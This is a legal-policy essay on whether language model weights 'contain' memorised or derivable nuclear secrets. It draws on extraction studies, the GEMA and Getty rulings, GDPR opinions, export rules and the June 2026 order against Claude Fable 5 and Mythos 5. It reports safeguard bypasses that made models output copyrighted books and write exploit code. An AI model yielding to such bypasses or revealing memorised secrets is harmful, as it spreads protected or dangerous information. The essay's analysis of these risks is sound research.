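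Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, which had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from just the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got it to generate almost all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

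An average would have hidden this, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection of pirated books used in the study. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. A developer's report of a low average memorisation rate is therefore almost no help in judging whether the model can output one particular secret.

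The results also show that the share of a book that counts as extractable from the same weights depends heavily on the threshold. About 96% of *Harry Potter* is extractable from Llama 3.1 70B if the law requires only a 0.1% chance per try. The share falls to 91% if the law requires a 1% chance, 75% for a 10% chance, and 43% for a 50% chance.

The answer also depends on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights hold the missing words in both cases, but someone needs a good deal of the book to extract them. A prompt that long might already reveal the important parts of a nuclear secret.

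Ahmed and colleagues put prices on extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover books from four commercial models through the companies' paid services. These were their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main extraction run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
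| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues had to get past safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, and they used different settings for each model, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers point out that the rest of the book may still be in the weights.

Better methods can also find more in the same weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The standard greedy test extracted 0.61% of them. Counting every passage the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing exactly raised the share to 1.42%, and allowing up to five small edits raised it to 2.57%. Such edits can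 be trivial. When the same researchers tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, one passage failed the exact test because of a space after a dash, although the model had a 78% chance of producing the version with that one change.

Measuring this kind of near-exact recovery by brute force can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. The new method follows only the most promising continuations and gets a useful minimum estimate with roughly the computation needed for 20 outputs. According to the book study, such searches can often produce, in a single attempt, a very close match to a passage that ordinary sampling would yield about once in 1,000 tries.

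This creates a problem for a law that treats information as secret from the moment it exists. If "contains" means that someone can recover the secret with reasonable effort, a file could become classified matter years after its release because a researcher published a better search method. One could say instead that the file was always classified and the new method only revealed this. That is more faithful to the born secret doctrine, but it would mean that people had been sharing classified matter when no available test could have detected the secret.

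Popular novels are also easy to memorise because copies and quotations of books such as *Harry Potter* are all over the internet. Hayes and colleagues found that models are more likely to output a phone number if it appears many times in the training data. A leaked secret on one obscure web page is much less likely to be memorised. But larger models generally memorise more, and the book study found that newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. Several of the models tested are now well behind the leading ones, so the results could understate what current models retain.

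### Ruling out lucky guesses

Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce a text without having memorised it. For example, a model that can add may correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data. They instead define memorisation by compression. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that it helps encode the passage in fewer bits than a reference model that captures the general patterns of the language would need. On this definition, the answer to a simple sum hardly counts as memorised, because the reference model can compute it too.

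Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a more direct check. They compare the probability a model gives to text from its training data with the probability it gives to similar text that it cannot have seen. This comparison can reveal false signs of memorisation. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model.

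Short matches are the most likely to mislead, because a model can sometimes predict a few words of a text it never trained on. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. Based on the later articles, the false positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match was much stronger evidence that the weights contained the passage.

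A nuclear secret could easily be shorter than ten tokens. It might be a single number or the choice of one material over another, and a model that is good at physics might guess it. A fair test would compare the probability the model gives to the true value with the probabilities it gives to plausible wrong ones. If the true value were far more probable, something in the weights would favour it, but the tester would still not know whether the model had stored the value or could infer it from other knowledge.

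The same study shows that weights can contain text that is hard to extract. For each book, the researchers took another by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training, and found the highest probability the model gave to any passage in it, excluding quotations from older works. They counted a passage in the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than that. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word, which the researchers defined as a 95% chance of success within 100,000 tries.

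Passages that left only the faintest traces had about a 10⁻²¹ chance of being produced on each try. At a thousand tries a second, reaching a 95% chance of producing one of those passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that the comparison shows the model memorised and that someone could get out within a realistic number of tries.

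### Do the weights hold a copy?

Researchers largely agree on what these experiments measured, but they disagree about how to describe it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a text is a copy of it. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, whether by ordinary prompting or any other means. They say the copying happens during training and the later output is only a symptom of it.

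Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who joked that a toothpick must infringe copyright too. With precise enough instructions for measuring the toothpick and translating the result, anyone could "find" today's *New York Times* on it, but all the information would be in the instructions. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model is not a neutral tool, because it is better at generating some texts than others. Later experiments support them. Llama 3.1 70B gives much of *The Da Vinci Code* a far higher probability than anything comparable in the author's later book, whereas a toothpick is no better at yielding an old novel than one published tomorrow. The instructions for recovering *Harry Potter* were also only a few words long, too short to contain the book's text.

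If Cooper and Grimmelmann are right, weights "contain" what they have memorised as soon as training ends, even if nobody can extract it in practice. If the same were true of Restricted Data, it would largely rule out Zhang and Henderson's exception for models that a developer can filter. But most of Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation would need rewriting, because a secret can be short, the model can reword it, and its source does not matter. Only the requirement that someone can reconstruct the information from the model carries over directly.

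The opposing view is that weights hold only a disposition to produce certain text. Hayes and colleagues write in a footnote that models "do not 'contain' bitwise or code-wise copies of their training data". *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the presence of information does not make something a copy, and that courts have looked at how easily people can retrieve it. Ordinary software opens a PDF exactly as the author saved it, while extraction from a model is unreliable and often depends on the user already having part of the text. The paper compares extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, or to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, which nobody would take as evidence that the brain holds a copy of the image.

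Haviv and colleagues would judge models by their outputs, and a legal scholar writing on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) similarly wants plaintiffs to prove memorisation by showing an infringing output. This is reasonable in copyright law, which is mainly concerned with what people do with an author's expression. It is less convincing for nuclear secrets, because a security officer would be very unlikely to release a hard drive with a deleted weapon design on it if a skilled person could restore the file.

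The disposition view would not take weights outside the regulations either, since the regulations cover anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta and worked on the book study, said he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or is "a set of instructions that allows us to create a copy on the fly". A file of instructions for producing a nuclear secret on request could well "reveal" the secret, even if it did not contain it.

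An intermediate position is that the answer depends on the extraction method. Cooper and colleagues hold that any claim of extraction is relative to a particular procedure and comparison. Failure with one method does not show that another would fail. On this view, whether weights contain a secret has no definite answer until someone specifies the method, the budget and the required chance of success.

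This approach seems the most useful for classification. Much of the argument between the other two camps is about the word "copy", and courts have so far disagreed on what it means. The regulations' test for classified matter does not depend on that word. A reviewer deciding whether to release a file needs to know who could get the secret out of it and how much effort that would take.

### Where to set the line

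The legal test cannot be merely whether a model could ever produce the secret, because every language model would meet it. With unrestricted sampling, a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. The test also should not require near-certainty on the first try, since anyone with an open-weight model can try again as often as they like.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for the number of tries or the probability. A developer might tolerate a high chance that a model repeats a stock phrase, but not that it repeats someone's personal details. They suggest setting the number of tries above what an adversary could make. A company that runs a closed model can enforce such a limit by restricting how many requests each customer makes. The developer of an open-weight model can't, and the tries of all the model's users add up. If 1,000 people each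 ask once, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting the secret, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it, though that person may not realize it.

Suppose a rule used the threshold that Cooper and colleagues gave as an illustration, a 95% chance of success within 100,000 tries, or about 0.003% per try. Each request in the *Harry Potter* runs cost about 1.4 cents with Gemini and 25 cents with Claude, so 100,000 tries would cost between about $1,400 and $25,000. Many individuals could afford the lower figure, and a government seeking nuclear weapons could pay for thousands of times as many tries. The threshold would therefore be too lenient for a rule meant to stop states, but it might be reasonable for one aimed at small groups.

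A stricter rule will cover more ordinary models, because the more tries the law allows, the more often a model will produce a short secret by luck. The comparison with plausible wrong answers would reduce this problem by excluding secrets that the model only guesses. Requiring that the method let an outsider tell the right answer from the wrong ones would also help.

Under a workable test, weights might therefore contain a piece of Restricted Data if they meet three conditions. The model must clearly favour the true answer over plausible false ones. A person without access to the secret must be able to obtain and recognise that answer by a documented method. And that method must succeed with a stated probability within a stated budget. The test would have to specify which methods reviewers use, how often to update them, and how much further training, if any, is allowed. The limit on training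 matters because a model that reveals nothing when questioned might reveal a great deal after a few hours of fine-tuning.

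## How copyright, privacy and export law treat weights

Judges and regulators in other fields have had to decide whether a model's weights contain what it learned. In November 2025, a Munich court found copyrighted song lyrics inside two of OpenAI's models, a week after a London court found no copyrighted photographs inside an image generator. European privacy regulators have disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data, and American export officials have mostly controlled weights regardless of what they contain. None of this binds the Energy Department or an American court interpreting the Atomic Energy Act, and these tests would give considerably different results from one another for a model that had learned a nuclear secret.

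### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics in their weights and could reproduce them almost verbatim, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

The case depended on the meaning of "reproduction". German law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works, and the European directive behind it covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". OpenAI replied that its models stored no particular text, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced.

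On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court ruled against OpenAI, finding that song lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in its models, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court compared the lyrics with the models' answers to simple prompts and thought the texts too long and complex for the match to be chance. It also relied on the probabilities the models gave to the tokens in the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*. The lyrics counted as copies even though they existed only as probabilities, because European case law includes copies that people can perceive only with equipment.

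The court found two separate acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI had relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted this for assembling the training data but not for the training itself, because lyrics that remain in a finished model serve no continuing analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

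OpenAI announced an appeal, and as of June 2026 the case was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the judgment stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended meaning by treating incidental memorisation as copying.

The Munich court treated a text's presence in a model as an infringement in its own right. If the same test were applied to Restricted Data, a model that had memorised a secret document would be classified matter with or without a filter. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view of memorisation would lead to the same result.

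Like the extraction experiments on books, the test could miss a secret that the model reworded, and a company without clearances could not run it.

### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stability had trained the model partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it took place in the United Kingdom.

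Getty then had to rely on a rule about imports. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article, and that the Act did not require them to hold copies of its photographs. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that Getty did not argue that the weights held such copies.

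Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Stability's use of copies during development did not make the model an infringing copy.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The central question is whether something intangible must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, as Burges Salmon explains. No British court had considered this question before.

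The London and Munich rulings differ in tone, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes them as a sharp contrast, but much of the difference comes from the evidence. The claimant in London did not allege that the weights stored any photographs, while the Munich judges had nine sets of lyrics that the models could reproduce. A court could consistently accept that a few works leave a copy in the weights and that most of the training set does not. The extraction experiments on books support this, since the same model had memorised one novel almost completely and another hardly at all.

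Applied to Restricted Data, the London ruling would mean that using a secret to make something does not make the result secret. A company whose training data included a leaked weapons document could publish its model if the weights had kept nothing from the document. That rule seems sensible for a private model trained on the public internet, but it would be risky for a weapons laboratory that fine-tunes a model on classified reports. There, the Energy Department's regulations require protection for anything that *might* contain a secret.

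If Getty won its appeal, the way a developer made the weights could be enough to make them infringing, regardless of what they contain. British law would then be closer to the cautious approach for laboratory models. But the effect would depend on how Stability supplied the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version brought the weights into the United Kingdom, while the web version ran on servers abroad and presumably would not infringe. Zhang and Henderson also distinguish between open and closed models, but they do so because a developer can filter a closed model, whereas the distinction in Getty's case would depend only on where the weights were.

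### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "personal data", meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Like the definition of Restricted Data, this definition depends on what the information is about, not on its form or who produced it. If weights contain personal data, the GDPR regulates even storing them, and people may be able to demand that a company correct or delete the information about them in the weights.

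In July 2024, the data protection commissioner for Hamburg, Germany, published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that language models do not store personal data. According to the paper, none of a model's tokens, or the numbers that relate them to one another, contains information about a particular person, unlike an IP address, which can be linked to one. The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but argued that such attacks might take disproportionate effort and that a matching output could be a coincidence.

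Under the Hamburg view, people's rights of correction and deletion apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to its weights. A company may also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, if its own handling of inputs and outputs complies with the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, declined to go that far. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, said that information from training data can remain in a model's parameters in mathematical form. Regulators must therefore decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant.

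The Board measures both against all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, a phrase from the GDPR's test for anonymity. Regulators should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, what else an attacker might know, and how the developer trained and released the model. A model that anyone can obtain needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees use, but regulators also have to consider people who get a model without permission. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice.

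Applied to nuclear information, the Hamburg test would give a simple rule that weights are never classified, although outputs sometimes are. But a compressed document is also a string of numbers that mean nothing individually, so the same reasoning would allow the release of a compressed weapon design, which nobody would accept. Researchers have since recovered nearly whole novels from models, which also makes it harder to say that the weights hold only fragments.

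The Board's test is much closer to what a classification official would need. Like the definition of "recoverable" given earlier, it depends on what someone could get from the weights, by which methods and with what resources. It also offers some support for Zhang and Henderson's distinction, because customers of a closed model have fewer ways to extract information than people who hold the weights. But this applies only while the developer keeps the weights secure. If a foreign intelligence service could plausibly steal them, an official would have to consider what the service could do with them.

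The phrase "reasonably likely" would also set a stricter standard if it were applied to nuclear secrets. Few people would spend a million dollars to get a stranger's telephone number out of a model, so an attack at that price is probably not "reasonably likely" in a privacy case. A government that wanted nuclear weapons might spend that much. The same weights could therefore be anonymous under the GDPR and still contain Restricted Data, even if the phone number and the secret were equally hard to extract.

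### The American export rule on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the list of controlled items as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, an amount of computing that only the largest developers could pay for.

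Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the diffusion rule exempted open-weight models. The export regulations generally do not apply to published technology or software, and a licence requirement would achieve little for a file that anyone can download. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

The entry included no test for what the weights contained. It would have required a licence for a very large closed model trained entirely on poetry, but not for a small one trained on missile designs. The bureau used computing power as a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be, which at least gave developers a number they could calculate without knowing any secrets.

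Export law would be a poor model for Restricted Data, as its exemption for published weights shows. Publishing information generally frees it from export controls, but it does not declassify anything under the Atomic Energy Act, whose Restricted Data rules exist largely to prevent publication. A developer could have escaped the 2025 export rule by releasing its weights to everyone, the step that most worries Zhang and Henderson.

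The rule never had any practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule covers access to chips and removes the entry for weights.

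### Outputs as technical data

American export law also controls technical information in any form. The State Department's rules cover "technical data" needed to design, produce or operate military equipment, and the Commerce Department's cover "technology" needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. Neither definition mentions who or what wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can therefore be subject to export control.

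The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had analysed such cases for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not try to get around safeguards, but they did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

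Export rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because they assume that a known sender gives known information to a known recipient. The developer of a closed model is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. But it does not know in advance what the model will write, and an expert may need hours to decide whether one answer is controlled. Whether the rules restrict an answer can also depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can easily lie about.

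The exemption for published information is also hard to apply to a model's answers. Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers only repeat what is already available. But a model can also combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and sending an answer to one user does not count as publishing it. A filter would have to check, before the answer appears, whether the same information has already been published.

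Some of these difficulties would be smaller for Restricted Data, because its definition does not vary with the user's nationality and publication elsewhere does not automatically declassify it. But it would be harder to identify. Export lists are public, so an expert outside government can at least try to apply them, while the detailed guides to what remains secret about nuclear weapons are often classified.

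### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond weights and outputs and tried to control access to a running model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from the public in April because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

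Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

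The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

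#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

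Officials call such a private notice an "is informed" letter, and had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian software developer. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked Lutnick what facts supported the finding and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the Act requires for emerging technologies.

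A more basic question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the clearest example of a controllable technology, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. A control on weights alone would have affected its foreign employees but hardly any customers. The bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

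Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on foreigners inside the United States, which requires a "release" of technology for an export to occur. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export.

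The word "reveal" would apply differently in a nuclear case. In the export dispute, the controlled item was the model, and an answer about a software flaw reveals very little of the model. Restricted Data is the information itself, so one answer could reveal all of it even if the user learned nothing about the weights. The Energy Department could object to such an answer without reading "export" broadly. But that objection would concern the output and would not show that the weights were classified.

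#### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirement and the list of approved organisations. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

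Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

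A legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026). He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

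The episode gives Zhang and Henderson's exception some practical support. The government accepted a better filter and the other commitments as enough to restore public access to Fable 5, and nobody required Anthropic to change the weights. The same underlying model also returned on different terms depending on its safeguards and customers. But the government was controlling how people could use the model, and it never had to decide what the weights contained.

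### The tests applied to Restricted Data

The last two columns show how each approach would treat a model that had learned a piece of Restricted Data.

| Law | Trigger | Test for "containing" | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German copyright (GEMA) | Reproducing a protected work | The model can reproduce the text from simple prompts | Covered if they memorised the text, even behind a filter | Covered if close to the original text |
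| British copyright (Getty) | Importing or dealing in an infringing copy | The file stores an actual copy | Covered only if a copy remains; training history is not enough | Not decided |
| GDPR, Hamburg paper | Processing personal data | Parameters hold only fragments, so nothing qualifies | Never covered | Covered |
| GDPR, Opinion 28/2024 | Processing personal data | More than an insignificant chance of extraction by means reasonably likely to be used | Depends on the methods, the cost and who could get access | Covered |
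| 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | Exporting weights of the largest closed models | None | Covered if large and closed, whatever they contain; exempt if published | Not covered |
| Technical data rules | Giving controlled information to a foreign person | The subject of the information, unless already published | Unsettled | Covered, but hard to identify in time |
| June 2026 order (lifted) | Giving a foreign person access to two named models | None | Covered by name, whatever they contain | Blocked along with all other access |

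## Information a model derives instead of storing

Courts and regulators have mostly considered what a model keeps from its training data. But a model might also produce a nuclear secret that no training document stated, by combining ordinary physics with scattered public facts. The born secret doctrine clearly covers a person who does this. It is much less clear whether the doctrine covers the weights of a model that could do it but hasn't yet. The closest precedents involve a journalist, a student and three young physicists, all of whom worked on weapon designs without using classified documents.

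### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, who wrote the 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted to ban nuclear weapons and thought that demystifying them would help. Morland (2005) describes how he pieced the article together. He compared the drawings in two encyclopaedia articles and interviewed five prominent experts, but none of them both knew the secret and helped him. *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, and he took public tours of six of the seven factories that made bomb components. He got the decisive hint in November 1978, when a veteran of the wartime bomb project remarked on something missing from one of the drawings.

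Morland therefore did not rely only on published material. He had no security clearance and had seen no classified documents, but some of what people told him may have been Restricted Data.

The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department in February 1979 to have its technical accuracy checked. Two officials decided that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite that part, the magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court decides the case in full. To get one, the government had to show that it would probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

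*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979) records the government's argument that much of the content of Morland's article had never been public. The government also argued that even public information becomes classifiable when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatens immediate and irreparable harm. On this argument, Morland's ability to write the article did not mean that its contents were available to everyone.

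The defence replied that any diligent person could find the same material. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive it from one of the encyclopaedia articles. Hans Bethe, whose own article the government had cut in 1950, swore on the government's behalf that the public literature did not reveal the main concepts.

Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's own contribution, since a writer needed some expertise to pick out the relevant facts and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this to how the physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few people who saw the photograph could have done.

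Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. His example was French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a point that now seems elementary. No other nuclear physicist noticed the error for about a year. He thought that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

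Zhang and Henderson treat the case as a guide to how courts might apply the Atomic Energy Act to AI. They see a "high chance" of liability for a model's nuclear output even if the model synthesised it from public sources. The ruling supports this only in part. Warren gave some weight to the argument about synthesis, but he mainly found that some of the content was not public, so he did not have to decide whether combining public facts would be enough by itself.

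In June the defence asked Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction. Two government weapons reports had turned up on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret. Several publications had also printed their own speculation. Warren refused the request on 15 June. He ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. He also saw a "distinct and marked difference" between specifying the key concepts and mentioning many ideas that might or might not matter.

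The magazine appealed. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear weapons information as a hobby and had worked out a cruder design. The government then abandoned the case as moot, meaning that the court had nothing useful left to decide. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, is dated 1 October and records only the dismissal. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

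No appeals court therefore reviewed Warren's reasoning, and there was never a trial. His opinion is a trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other judges, so Parker (2009) goes too far in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* by writing that it continues to provide precedent for classification decisions. Other judges would probably still read it closely, because they would have little else to consult.

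The government has since passed up at least one chance to test the doctrine again. In 2015, Energy Department reviewers asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his book about the hydrogen bomb but did not try to stop its publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015).

### What a student and three physicists worked out

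John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using declassified reports, his own calculations and telephone calls to companies. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. A later article in Time also says the government classified it.

That account is doubtful. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who supervised the paper, gave it an A and took it out of circulation, and the government never seized it. It seems that someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design and Phillips went to the FBI, whereas Time reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. The paper might have been Restricted Data under the born secret doctrine without any official decision, but the episode is weak evidence of what the government does when an outsider derives a secret.

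Dyson later wrote that the design was too sketchy for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode. He was alarmed by how quickly a 20-year-old had gathered the information.

The Nth Country Experiment was a more careful test. According to the National Security Archive (2025), in 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a militarily significant nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design they considered credible.

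The laboratory gave the physicists security clearances at the start because any weapon design information they created would be born classified. Nobody classified their university training or the books they read. But when the Energy Department later released the final report, its reviewers blacked out the list of unclassified publications the physicists had used. The reviewers evidently thought a list of the useful publications was worth protecting, even though each one was public.

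This reasoning underlies classification by compilation, and it suggests how the rule might apply to models. A general model learns from an enormous and mostly indiscriminate body of text, so its training data is hardly a selection. If a company instead fine-tuned a model on a few hundred public papers that an expert had chosen for their relevance to weapons, the department would have a better argument that the choice added something secret and that the weights reflected it.

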